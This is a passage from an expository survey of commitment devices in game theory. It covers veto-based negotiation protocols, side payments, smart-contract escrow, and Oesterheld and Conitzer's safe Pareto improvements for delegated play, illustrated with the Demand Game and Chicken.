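| Left | Player 3 | (3, 3, 3, 3) or (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Right, if player 2 passes to player 4 | Player 4 | (4, 4, −3, 4) or (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Right, if player 2 passes to player 3 | Player 3 | (−1, −1, −1, −1) or (2, 5, −2, −2) |

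The organiser begins by asking player 3 about the left side. Player 3 wants to stop player 4 from choosing (4, 4, −3, 4), and can do so only by threatening to commit to (2, 5, −2, −2) afterwards. Player 2 would prefer that outcome, and it would give player 4 −2. But the threat works only if player 1 would go right to get 2, so the left side must be worth less than 2 to her. Player 3 therefore commits to (1, 1, 1, 1) instead of (3, 3, 3, 3). Player 4 backs down and commits to (0, 0, 0, 0), player 1 goes left, and everyone gets 1. Without commitments, the players would have reached (4, 4, −3, 4), which is efficient.

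Changing the order doesn't solve the problem in general. Arieli and colleagues construct a larger four-player tree in which every order leads to an inefficient outcome for some payoffs. They leave the three-player case open. They also find an exception in what they call quitting games, where each player in turn either ends the game or passes the decision on. In these games, asking the last player first and working backwards gives an efficient outcome with any number of players.

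### Commitments that need everyone's approval

Xiong reaches the opposite conclusion about larger groups by changing when a commitment becomes binding. In his protocol, the players negotiate for up to K rounds. In each round, they take turns announcing a complete strategy and then vote on the whole set of announcements. If everyone approves, the strategies become binding. A single rejection cancels them all and starts the next round. If all K rounds fail, the players play the base game without commitments.

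Anyone who rejects the first proposal moves the group to a negotiation with one fewer round, so adding a round can't make any player worse off. Xiong also shows that if the shorter negotiation would end inefficiently, an extra round makes everyone strictly better off, because some player can steer the group towards an outcome that all prefer. A game with finitely many outcomes allows only finitely many such improvements, and one more round than there are outcomes is enough to reach an efficient result. If no player is indifferent between different outcomes, every subgame perfect equilibrium is then efficient. Otherwise, at least one is.

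The veto also protects each player's default payoff. In the Left-Right game, player 1 would get 2 without commitments, so she would veto (1, 4). The only efficient outcome that gives both players at least 2 is (3, 3). In the four-player game, players 1, 2 and 4 would veto anything that gave them less than 4, and the group would stay at (4, 4, −3, 4).

The guarantee requires that nobody can make commitments outside the protocol. If driver 1 has already locked her steering wheel, a vote cannot undo that. Xiong's theorem also assumes that players move in turn and see all earlier moves. For games such as Chicken, where players move simultaneously, he makes every equilibrium efficient by adding a severe penalty for everyone if the last round fails, so that a veto in that round no longer returns a player to the default.

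### Promises to pay

Players can also change a game by promising each other money. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player makes a binding promise to pay the other 2 if the other cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 3. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2 and the defector gets 4 − 2 = 2. Against a cooperator, a player now gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Against a defector, a player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is dominant.

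An outsider can sometimes achieve a similar effect without paying anything. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* describes another result by Monderer and Tennenholtz, that for any pure Nash equilibrium, an outsider can make each player's equilibrium action dominant by promising payments that don't fall due in that equilibrium. To support the equilibrium in Chicken where driver 1 dares and driver 2 swerves, the outsider could promise driver 1 a payment of 11 if both dare and driver 2 a payment of 3 if both swerve. Those actions are then dominant, so neither payment falls due. The drivers must still believe that the outsider could pay.

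When players write the promises themselves, they can use them against each other. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, explain a result published by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie in 2005. In some games with efficient outcomes, every equilibrium becomes inefficient once all players can simultaneously promise unlimited payments. Geffner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a lopsided version of Chicken:

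| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Driver 1 dares | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total is 3, which the drivers get if driver 1 swerves and driver 2 dares. But driver 1 can promise to pay driver 2 20 only in that case, which changes driver 1's payoff there from 1 to −19. Daring is now dominant for her, so driver 2 swerves. She gets 2 instead of 1 and never pays, while the total falls from 3 to 2. Her generous-looking promise works like the fine for swerving in the first section. If driver 2 makes a similar promise at the same time, daring is dominant for both and they crash.

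Payments can also be too small. In another example from the paper, two players each choose A or B. They get 0 each if both choose A and −2 each if their choices differ. If both choose B, player 1 gets 10 and player 2 gets −3. Their combined payoff is highest at (B, B), but once both expect B, player 2 would get −2 by switching to A. Player 1 therefore only needs to pay him 1 to keep him at B, which leaves him with −2 instead of the 0 he would have had without payments.

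A final vote that could cancel all promises would prevent both problems. Geffner and colleagues consider such a vote unrealistic, because it assumes that players can void each other's binding contracts. They propose a staged protocol instead. In each round, every player can promise additional payments, up to a small cap for each outcome, either to other players or to nobody (burning the money). All promises are public and remain in force. The players then vote on whether to continue, and a new round begins only if all agree. Otherwise they play the game with the promises made so far.

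In the A-B game with a cap of 1, player 1 promises another 1 for (B, B) in each of six rounds. This moves the payoffs there from (10, −3) to (4, 3), and the players then stop negotiating and choose B. If anyone departs from this plan, they end the negotiation and both choose A, which gives them 0 each. The cap keeps each round of promises too small to stop (A, A) from being an equilibrium, so the threat to return to it remains credible throughout. Geffner and colleagues compare the process to disarmament in small steps, where neither side gives up enough at once to become vulnerable.

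Their theorem applies to any finite game and any Nash equilibrium of it that is "non-degenerate", a technical condition that excludes some equilibria an arbitrarily small promise could destroy. If a division of the highest possible total payoff makes every player strictly better off than in that equilibrium, some subgame perfect equilibrium of the staged protocol produces it.

In the ordinary version of Chicken, the highest total is 6. If the drivers would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, each must get more than 8/3, which allows (3, 3) and a narrow range of divisions around it. If they would otherwise play the equilibrium worth (5, 1), the total is already 6, so no division can give both of them more. The theorem doesn't determine which division the players will choose. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a fallback such as an equal split of the gains.

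Other schemes give the players less protection. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), a mediator announces strategies and payments, and the plan must leave each player with at least their minimax payoff, which is only 1 in ordinary Chicken.

### What an enforcer can verify

All these arrangements need an enforcer, and an enforcer can only act on what it can verify. A court usually acts after a breach and relies on evidence. It could fine a driver for swerving if witnesses saw her swerve. It would have more trouble enforcing a promise about how she would have reacted to a different opponent, unless she had put her policy in writing. A judgment is also of little use against someone who cannot pay.

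Escrow deals with the problem of payment by having a third party hold the money beforehand and release it under agreed conditions. A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain (a public ledger maintained by many computers), can do this automatically. Other players can read the program and know that its creator cannot control or change it once it is running, so it meets the two requirements for a virtual delegate from the first section. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) studies how players can use such contracts to commit to how they will react to others' actions.

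A smart contract can check deposits, payments and the exact text of other contracts, which is all the equality program requires, but it cannot check whether a parcel arrived. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) compares two escrow contracts that handle this limitation differently.

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari designed the first for digital goods. The seller publishes a hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents, and both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract computes the hash again. If it matches the published one, the seller gets the price and the buyer loses his deposit. Otherwise, the buyer gets a refund and the seller loses her deposit.

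Schwartzbach designed the other contract for goods that a program cannot check. If the buyer disputes the delivery and the seller contests this, both stake a deposit. An oracle (an outside procedure for establishing the facts) then decides who was honest. It errs in fewer than half of cases.

The contract with the exact check is the one a seller can exploit, even though it sounds safer. Suppose a file is worth 150 to the buyer, the price is 100 and his deposit is 20. The seller first deploys a second contract that will deliver the correct file only if the buyer commits to disputing it, and will otherwise send a wrong one. If he refuses, he gets a refund and ends up with 0. If he complies, he gets the file but loses the dispute and his deposit, and ends up with 30. He therefore complies, although an honest sale would have given him 50. The seller gains nothing in this version, so the attack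 assumes that she will harm the buyer when she loses nothing by it.

The attack works only because the buyer can also deploy contracts. The seller has to deliver before he responds, so she needs a commitment from him to base her decision on. Landis and Schwartzbach show that if only one of the two can deploy a contract, the outcome doesn't change.

Schwartzbach's contract resists the attack because the oracle is fallible. If a seller forced the buyer into a false dispute, the oracle might wrongly rule against her, so she prefers an honest sale. The deposit must stay within limits, but these are wide, from about 11 to 900 for a price of 100 and an error rate of 10%.

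### When one contract comes first

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) models deploying a contract as removing some of one's own future moves from the game tree. A single contract has the same effect as Stackelberg leadership. If two players deploy contracts in turn, the first contract can also respond to the content of the second, so its owner can punish the other player for making an unwanted commitment. Deploying first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy a contract that commits them to nothing.

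Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate the advantage of deploying a contract first with a game in which player 2 can give player 1 a coin or keep it, and player 1 can then trigger a nuclear war that is disastrous for both. Without contracts, player 2 keeps the coin, because player 1 would never carry out the threat. If player 1 first deploys a contract that automatically retaliates when player 2 keeps the coin, player 2 hands it over. But if player 2 first deploys a contract that always keeps the coin, player 1 has nothing to gain from retaliating.

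The first mover can also choose among the many bargains that the folk theorems allow. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach consider only contracts that do not randomise, but randomising can increase the first mover's advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1 could deploy a contract that cooperates 34% of the time if player 2's contract always cooperates, and defects otherwise. Player 2 gets 1.02 on average by accepting and at most 1 by refusing. If player 2 accepts, player 1 gets 3.66 on average, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Deploying in turn avoids the clash between incompatible programs, but it gives nearly all the gains to whoever deploys first.

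In a larger group, a third player may be able to protect the target of a threat. Landis and Schwartzbach give an example where the third player can make the threat ineffective by deploying a counter-threat before anyone else. Deploying it last doesn't work, because the third player would then have to harm themselves by carrying it out, and the others know this.

Sometimes the threats help almost everyone. In earlier work on blockchain fees, Landis and Schwartzbach found that one user could deploy a contract that gets their own transaction processed for free and forces the other users into a lottery for the remaining space in a block of the ledger. All users benefit at the expense of the miner, who controls what goes into the block and would normally collect their fees.

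Players may find it hard to tell whether such an attack is possible. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if letting players deploy contracts, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. An efficient algorithm can check this for two players who see all earlier moves. With three players and some hidden moves, the problem is NP-hard even if only one player can deploy a contract, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

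## Safe Pareto improvements through changed instructions

Most agreements in Chicken are attractive only if they are better than what would have happened otherwise, and the drivers disagree about what that is. Oesterheld and Conitzer found an approach that doesn't require resolving this disagreement. The principals let their delegates settle the game as they would have anyway, but change the delegates' instructions so that conflict does less damage.

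### The Demand Game

Their example is the dispute over the oil-rich desert from the first section. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, each decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An army can invade the desert or stay at home to defend the country. A country without an army can still demand the desert by sending its leader. This gives each country four actions (Aliceland's payoff comes first):

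| | Army, demand | Army, refrain | No army, demand | No army, refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army, demand | −5, −5 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Army, refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| No army, demand | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| No army, refrain | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both armies demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war and get −5 each. If only one country has an army, it invades the other and gets 5. If neither has an army and both leaders demand the desert, nobody gets hurt and each country gets 1. These payoffs are from Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 conference paper. They put war at −3 in a later draft, which doesn't affect the argument.

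Having an army and refraining from demanding the desert strictly dominates both unarmed actions, because it gives a country a higher payoff whatever the other country does. For example, it gives 0 instead of −5 against a country that has an army and demands the desert. Deleting the unarmed actions leaves only the four outcomes in the top left corner of the table.

This reduced game is Chicken. Doubling its payoffs and adding 1 gives the two drivers' payoffs, with war in place of the crash. Two games are isomorphic if they become identical after relabelling the actions and rescaling each player's payoffs, which means multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant. Rescaling doesn't change which outcomes or gambles over outcomes a player prefers.

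### Why the parliaments don't estimate the odds

The two parliaments are the principals, and their expert commissions are the delegates. By default, each commission makes whatever demands it thinks best for its country. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions have no interests of their own, but the commissions may still fail to coordinate.

If the parliaments could estimate the probability of each outcome, they could calculate their average payoffs and agree on something better. For example, if they expected the mixed equilibrium, in which each army demands the desert with probability 1/6, each country would get 5/6 on average. Both would then do better by agreeing to refrain, which is worth 1 to each.

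Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parliaments cannot or will not make such estimates. The parliaments delegated the decision because they could not evaluate the game well themselves, and there is no generally accepted procedure for choosing among equilibria. The Demand Game is symmetric, so one could argue for its symmetric equilibrium, but many disputes are not symmetric. Economists call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight.

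Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that even parliaments with estimates may not reveal them honestly. A parliament can demand more for giving up the default if it says its commission was certain to win the desert.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for changes to the delegates' instructions that leave no principal worse off, however the delegates would have played under the original ones. A parliament with several theories about how the commissions think can accept such a change without deciding which theory is right.

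### Changing the instructions

The parliaments first forbid armies, so each commission can only choose whether to send the leader to demand the desert. This prevents war, but it isn't safe for both countries. Demanding the desert now strictly dominates refraining, because it gives 1 instead of 0 if the other leader demands the desert, and 2 instead of 1 if the other refrains. Both commissions therefore send their leaders to demand it, and each country gets 1. If Aliceland would have won the desert without the ban, its payoff falls from 2 to 1, so a parliament that expects to win would reject the ban.

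To solve this problem, the parliaments also change what the commissions want. They tell each commission to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war, perhaps by paying the commissions according to this table:

| | Bobbesia's commission demands | Bobbesia's commission refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland's commission demands | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland's commission refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

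These payoffs are the same as in the reduced Demand Game, so each commission has the same reasons to demand the desert or give way as it had when armies were available. But if both demand it, each country gets 1, even though the commissions' payoffs are the same as if there had been a war.

Finally, each parliament tells its commission to follow the new instruction only if the other commission has received the matching one. If Aliceland gave up its army unconditionally, Bobbesia could keep its own and invade, which would give Bobbesia 5 and Aliceland −5.

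The commissions are no less likely to fail to coordinate under the new instructions, but the failure is now harmless. The instructions also leave open who gets the desert, so the parliaments don't have to agree on that first.

### The definition

Let Π(G) be the outcome that results when the delegates play game G. The principals may be very uncertain about what it is. Changing the instructions gives the delegates a different game, G′, in which they choose from some or all of their original actions and may have new payoffs. G′ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on G if it is certain that

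uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every principal i.

Here uᵢ is the principal's own payoff, not the one assigned to the delegate. The improvement is strict if at least one principal also has a positive probability of doing better. Some later papers, including *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), use the term only for changes that strictly improve at least one possible outcome.

The definition of an SPI compares individual outcomes, not average payoffs. The agreement that both armies will refrain is better on average than the mixed equilibrium, but it is not an SPI because the commissions might have reached (2, 0) without it, which is better for one side.

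The Prisoner's Dilemma has a simpler SPI. Both delegates would certainly defect by default, so ordering both to cooperate raises each principal's payoff from 1 to 3. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call an SPI simple if every possible outcome under the new instructions is at least as good for everyone as every possible outcome under the default ones. The SPI in the Demand Game is not simple, because Aliceland could get 0 under the new instructions and could have got 2 under the default ones. Its guarantee therefore depends on how the delegates' choices under the new instructions relate to their choices under the default ones.

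The definition can also cover changes other than new payoffs and fewer actions. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* counts any transformation of the players' programs as a safe Pareto improvement if it guarantees a Pareto improvement.

### Outcome correspondences

Oesterheld and Conitzer relate two games, G and G′, with an outcome correspondence, a rule Φ that assigns to each outcome of G a set of outcomes of G′. The correspondence holds if the outcome of G′ is certain to be in the set that Φ assigns to the outcome of G, written Π(G′) ∈ Φ(Π(G)) with certainty.

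For example, Φ could map war to the unarmed clash. If the correspondence holds and the commissions would have gone to war under the old instructions, they will both demand the desert under the new ones. We can't infer from this how likely war was.

If Φ assigns the empty set to an outcome of G, that outcome cannot occur. If Φ assigns the set of all outcomes of G′ to each outcome of G, the correspondence always holds but is uninformative. Correspondences can be reversed. They can also be combined, so one from G to G′ and one from G′ to G″ give one from G to G″.

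A correspondence is Pareto-improving if every outcome it assigns is at least as good for every principal as the original outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that G′ is an SPI on G if and only if there is a Pareto-improving correspondence from G to G′.

If a Pareto-improving correspondence holds, the outcome of G′ must be among those assigned to the outcome of G, all of which are at least as good for every principal, so G′ is an SPI. Conversely, suppose that G′ is an SPI, and let Φ assign to each outcome of G all the outcomes of G′ that are at least as good for every principal. The outcome of G′ is then certain to be in the assigned set, so the correspondence holds.

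The theorem lets the principals compare two games without predicting the outcome of either. They still need assumptions about the delegates to justify believing that a particular correspondence holds.

Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the approach in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), where the chooser may be someone outside the game, such as a friend who decides which of two games the players will play. The same reasoning can help a designer compare rules or institutions that each have several equilibria.

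### Two assumptions about the delegates

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions:

- **Elimination:** delegates never play a strictly dominated action, and removing one from the game doesn't change how they play.
- **Isomorphism:** if two games have no strictly dominated actions and are isomorphic, the delegates play them in corresponding ways.

Applying the elimination assumption repeatedly implies that the delegates play any game as they would play its reduced game. The assumption can fail if the delegates can make further commitments or play the game many times. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a delegate might cooperate now to encourage the other to cooperate later.

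The assumption doesn't extend to weak dominance, where one action is never worse than another and is sometimes better. In some games, deleting weakly dominated actions leaves a single outcome, but which one depends on the order of deletion. If these deletions never changed how the delegates play, the delegates would have to reach different outcomes at once. Strict dominance avoids this contradiction because the order of deletion doesn't affect the reduced game.

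Two games can be isomorphic in more than one way, which complicates the isomorphism assumption. Rock–Paper–Scissors, for example, is isomorphic to itself, because replacing Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock leaves the same game. If delegates had to respect every isomorphism, those who played Rock would also have to play Paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that at least one of the isomorphisms describes how the delegates play. The principals don't need to know which, because if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, they all are.

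To show that the two assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each delegate owns a book of reduced games. Each page describes one game and gives a recommended action. Every reduced game is isomorphic to exactly one game in the book. A delegate deletes the dominated actions from the game at hand, finds the matching page and translates the recommended action back. If there are several ways to translate, the delegates use the same rule to choose one.

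Delegates who play this way satisfy both assumptions. Their books can contain different recommendations, so Aliceland's and Bobbesia's commissions might both find "demand" in their own books. The assumptions therefore require only that each delegate treat equivalent games alike, not that the delegates coordinate well. Real players may or may not treat equivalent games alike.

### Deriving the improvement

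The SPI in the Demand Game follows in two steps. By the elimination assumption, the commissions play the full game as they would play its reduced game, in which both countries have armies. By the isomorphism assumption, they play the reduced game in the same way as the unarmed game with the new payoffs. Combining the two correspondences gives:

| What the commissions would have done | Countries' payoffs | What they do instead | Countries' payoffs |
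|---|---|---|---|
| Both armies demand | −5, −5 | Both leaders demand | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland's army demands | 2, 0 | Only Aliceland's leader demands | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia's army demands | 0, 2 | Only Bobbesia's leader demands | 0, 2 |
| Both armies refrain | 1, 1 | Both leaders refrain | 1, 1 |

No country does worse in any row, so the correspondence is Pareto-improving and the unarmed game is an SPI. The SPI is strict if war had any chance of happening. The parliaments don't need to know that chance, but it determines how much they gain. If the commissions would have played the mixed equilibrium, war would have had probability 1/36. Replacing the war payoff of −5 with 1 then raises each country's average payoff by 6/36, from 5/6 to 1.

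Sauerberg and Oesterheld use a shorter definition that includes the two assumptions. They call G′ an SPI on G if the two reduced games are isomorphic and moving from each outcome of the reduced G to its counterpart in the reduced G′ makes nobody worse off and somebody better off. They treat simple SPIs separately.

### Making the instructions an equilibrium

The parliaments also need a reason not to cheat. If Aliceland instructs its commission to play the unarmed game, Bobbesia might be tempted to send an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prevent this with a program game in which each program can use a new command telling the delegate to play a specified game as well as it can. A parliament can use this command without understanding how its commission will decide.

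Both parliaments then submit the same program: "If the other program is the same as this one, play the unarmed game with the new payoffs. Otherwise, send the army to demand the desert." If Bobbesia submits anything else, it faces an army that demands the desert, and the most it can get is 0, by having an army and not demanding the desert. If it submits the matching program, it gets 0, 1 or 2, depending on what the commissions do. Neither parliament can gain by deviating, so the two programs form a program equilibrium.

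Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that every SPI can be played in some program equilibrium, provided that the default gives each principal at least their minimax payoff. As in Tennenholtz's theorem, the programs punish any principal who deviates by holding them to this payoff. For each principal, therefore,

payoff from the SPI ≥ default payoff ≥ minimax payoff ≥ payoff from deviating.

The first inequality holds because the change is an SPI, the second is the condition in the theorem, and the third comes from the punishment. The second can fail because delegates who don't coordinate may do very badly. Suppose war were so likely by default that Bobbesia would get −2 on average, and some other SPI raised this only to −1. Bobbesia could do better by rejecting the SPI and having its army refrain, which guarantees at least 0. The SPI above doesn't have this problem, because none of its outcomes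 gives either country less than 0.

The principals could also use contracts with human delegates. Aliceland might agree by contract to pay its commission according to the new table if Bobbesia has signed an equivalent contract with its own commission. Alternatively, the principals could use a joint contract that takes effect only once both parliaments have signed.

The conditional instruction provides the commitment, whereas in Sen and Raub's method the new payoffs do. Here, the new payoffs ensure that the delegates still face an equivalent game.

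### When only one side can commit

The SPI in the Demand Game needs both parliaments, because a country that disarms alone gets invaded. In some other games, one principal can create an SPI without any commitment from the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a unilateral SPI.

In their simplest example, player 1's robot can steal a shared resource or refrain, and player 2's robot can control access to the resource or leave it free:

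| | Control | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Steal | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| Refrain | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Stealing strictly dominates refraining for player 1. Player 2 therefore controls access, and the payoffs are (1, 2). If player 1 instead commits her robot to refraining, player 2's best reply is to leave access free, and both get 4. This is a safe Pareto improvement, but it is also ordinary Stackelberg leadership.

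The Complicated Temptation Game adds a choice that dominance can't settle. Each robot also works on project A or project B. Player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B, but the robots generally achieve more if they choose the same project:

| | Control, A | Control, B | Free, A | Free, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal, A | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Steal, B | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| Refrain, A | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
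| Refrain, B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 5 |

For either project, stealing strictly dominates refraining for robot 1. With the refraining actions removed, control strictly dominates free access for robot 2. The reduced game is therefore the top left corner. It has one pure equilibrium on project A and another on project B. The players don't know which one their robots would reach, or whether the robots would choose the same project.

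Suppose player 1 forbids her robot to steal. Robot 2 then has no reason to control access, because free access always earns player 2 at least 2 instead of 0. The robots are left with the bottom right corner, where both players do better than in the top left. But the ban also changes robot 1's choice between projects. When stealing was possible, A was better for robot 1 if robot 2 chose A with probability above 1/4. Now this probability has to be above 1/3. The robots might therefore settle on a different project than they would have by default, which could leave one player worse off.

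Player 1 can prevent this by also changing her robot's payoffs. If the robot refrains and access is free, she assigns it the payoffs it would have had for the same two projects with stealing and control:

| | Free, A | Free, B |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain, A | 4, 2 + 1 | 1, 1 + 1 |
| Refrain, B | 1, 1 + 1 | 2, 4 + 1 |

Player 2's payoffs are his real ones, and each happens to be exactly 1 higher than in the reduced game. The two games are therefore isomorphic, and the robots should choose the same projects as before. The players' real payoffs change as follows:

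| Projects of robots 1 and 2 | Default payoffs | Payoffs with the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| A and A | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| A and B | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B and A | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| B and B | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Both players gain at least 1 in every case. Player 2 gives his robot its usual instructions, and he could even choose his action himself after seeing player 1's instructions to her robot.

### Why not simply take the Stackelberg payoff?

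If only player 1 can commit, it seems she could do better than with the SPI by ordering her robot to refrain and work on project A. Player 2's best reply is free access and project A, which gives her 5 and him 3. With the SPI, she gets 5 only if both robots choose A, and otherwise 2 or 3.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this is often the right way to analyse such a situation, but they doubt that the other side will always play a best reply to a commitment that treats it unfairly. If both robots would have chosen project B by default, player 2 would have got 4, so the order to work on A reduces his payoff by 1. He could retaliate by controlling access, which would leave both players with nothing.

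They compare this to the Ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide some money and a responder accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about the money should accept even a very small share, but in experiments people often end up with an equal split. Anger at unfair treatment seems to work as a commitment to reject low offers. A player could also commit to retaliation beforehand, or retaliate to build a reputation for resisting coercion.

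Player 2 has no such reason to resist an SPI, because an SPI never leaves him worse off than the default. A reputation for accepting SPIs would help him by encouraging others to offer them.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely retaliation is. Suppose player 1 expects both robots to choose project B, so the SPI would give her 3. If player 2 retaliates against the Stackelberg commitment with probability r, that commitment gives her 5(1 − r) on average, which is more than the SPI gives her when r is below 40%. A player who cares only about her own payoff should therefore take the Stackelberg payoff against someone who always plays a best reply.

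### Where the improvements come from

Changed instructions can only lead to outcomes that already exist in the base game. The Demand Game has an SPI because it contains unarmed actions that the commissions would never choose by default. Ordinary Chicken has no such actions, and no SPI for it follows from the two assumptions.

To see why, suppose a game has no strictly dominated actions. Any isomorphic replacement must have just as many actions, so it uses them all and can only rearrange the outcomes. The sum of a principal's payoffs over all outcomes stays the same, so if one outcome improves for that principal, another must get worse. The only possible SPIs are simple ones, such as telling the delegates to play a single outcome that is at least as good for everyone as all the others. Chicken has no such outcome, because none is at least as good for both drivers as both (5, 1) and (1, 5).

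Principals can avoid this limit with token games, in which the delegates choose between meaningless labels and the principals have committed to act on the result.

The number of spare actions must also match the number of actions left after elimination. Suppose Aliceland has two kinds of army that would do equally well against an armed Bobbesia but slightly differently against an unarmed one. Aliceland then has three actions left after elimination, since it can demand the desert with either army or refrain, but only two unarmed actions to replace them. The two assumptions now give only trivial SPIs, even though the dispute has hardly changed. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest an extra assumption that lets the principals treat duplicate actions as one, which restores the original SPI.

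### How hard it is to find one

To look for an SPI that involves all the principals, one first deletes the strictly dominated actions, which a computer can do quickly. One then matches each remaining action with a distinct action of the same player in the full game, so that every outcome is replaced by one at least as good for all principals. The principals can assign the delegates any payoffs, so they can always make the replacement game isomorphic to the reduced game.

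In the Demand Game, each country can match its two remaining actions with four actions in 4 × 3 = 12 ways, so there are 144 combinations to check for the two countries. If each player had 40 actions and 20 remained, each would have about 3 × 10²⁹ possible matchings.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, even with two players, deciding whether such an SPI exists is NP-complete, although checking a proposed one is easy. The problem is also NP-complete for strict SPIs and for unilateral ones.

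The proof uses subgraph isomorphism, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a small network appears inside a larger one. A payoff table can represent a network, with a row and a column for each point and a higher payoff where a line connects two points. Matching the actions of the reduced game with actions of the full game then amounts to placing the small network inside the larger one so that each of its lines falls on one of the larger network's lines. A fast method for finding SPIs would therefore also solve subgraph isomorphism quickly.

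The search is still manageable if few actions survive elimination. If the full game has m actions and the reduced game has l, counting all players' actions together, the time needed grows at most in proportion to mˡ, so the full game can be large as long as l stays small. The number of SPIs can grow exponentially with the size of the game, which makes it hard for principals to compare them all, and they would still have to choose one. With token games, by contrast, deciding whether a strict SPI exists takes only polynomial time if the principals know which outcomes are possible by default.

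Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often SPIs exist by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games in which players could also burn money or pay each other produced SPIs substantially more often than changed instructions did. When the delegates also ruled out actions strictly dominated by a random mixture of other actions, the share of games with an SPI rose for every method, by between 11.3% and 53.4% in relative terms. Random payoffs lack the structure of a real dispute, so these results don't show how often two countries would find a harmless substitute for war.

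## Do players treat equivalent games alike?

The improvement in the Demand Game is safe only if the commissions play isomorphic games in corresponding ways and never use strictly dominated actions. Suppose Aliceland's commission would have won the desert by sending an army under the original instructions, but hesitates to send its leader under the new ones. Aliceland then gets 1 instead of 2, so the change has hurt it.

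### Delegates who satisfy both assumptions

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the two assumptions can hold together by imagining books with one page for each reduced game and its isomorphic versions. Suppose the page for Chicken labels the aggressive action 1, and both commissions' books recommend 1. In the full Demand Game, the commissions delete the unarmed actions, turn to this page and translate 1 as "send the army to demand the desert", so they go to war. In the unarmed game with the new payoffs, they have nothing to delete, so they turn straight to the same page and translate 1 as "send the leader", which leads to the harmless clash.

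The same reasoning works for any game. Deleting a strictly dominated action doesn't change the reduced game, so the delegates still arrive at the same page. Isomorphic reduced games share a page, and translating from one game to the page and then to the other game is an isomorphism.

Each page recommends a definite action. If the commissions instead rolled dice separately for each game, equivalent games would have the same probabilities of each outcome, but the outcome of one would no longer determine the other's. Aliceland could win the desert under the old instructions and lose it under the new ones through bad luck alone. The guarantee would then cover only average payoffs. Nobody can watch the same people make the same decision under both sets of instructions, so experiments can test only this weaker version, by comparing how often different groups choose each action.

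### Why the dominance must be strict

The elimination assumption can't cover weakly dominated actions, because the order of deletion can change which actions are left. For example:

| | Player 2: Left | Player 2: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Top | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: Middle | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Player 1: Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Middle weakly dominates both Top and Bottom. If the delegates delete Top first, Right weakly dominates Left, because Right is equally good for player 2 against Middle and better against Bottom. The delegates then delete Left, and player 2 plays Right. But if they delete Bottom first, Left weakly dominates Right, and player 2 plays Left.

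The order of deletion matters because Right is better than Left only against Bottom, so deleting Bottom removes the only reason to prefer Right. A strictly dominated action is worse against everything the other player can do, so it stays worse when some of the other player's actions are deleted. The action that dominates it can be deleted only if a third action dominates both. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that deleting actions under some other forms of dominance, including strict dominance by a random mixture of actions, also gives the same result in any order. Principals who trust their delegates to recognise actions dominated in these ways could use a stronger elimination assumption.

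### Games with more than one isomorphism

Because Rock–Paper–Scissors is isomorphic to itself, Oesterheld and Conitzer require delegates to respect only one of the isomorphisms between two games. They also apply this requirement only to reduced games. To explain why, they imagine two versions of Rock–Paper–Scissors with an extra, strictly dominated action. A player who takes this action resigns and pays the opponent $10 if the opponent plays Rock in the first version, or Paper in the second.

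The only isomorphism between these versions maps Rock to Paper. If the isomorphism assumption covered unreduced games, delegates who played Rock in one version would have to play Paper in the other. But the elimination assumption implies that they play both versions as they would play ordinary Rock–Paper–Scissors, so they would play Rock in both.

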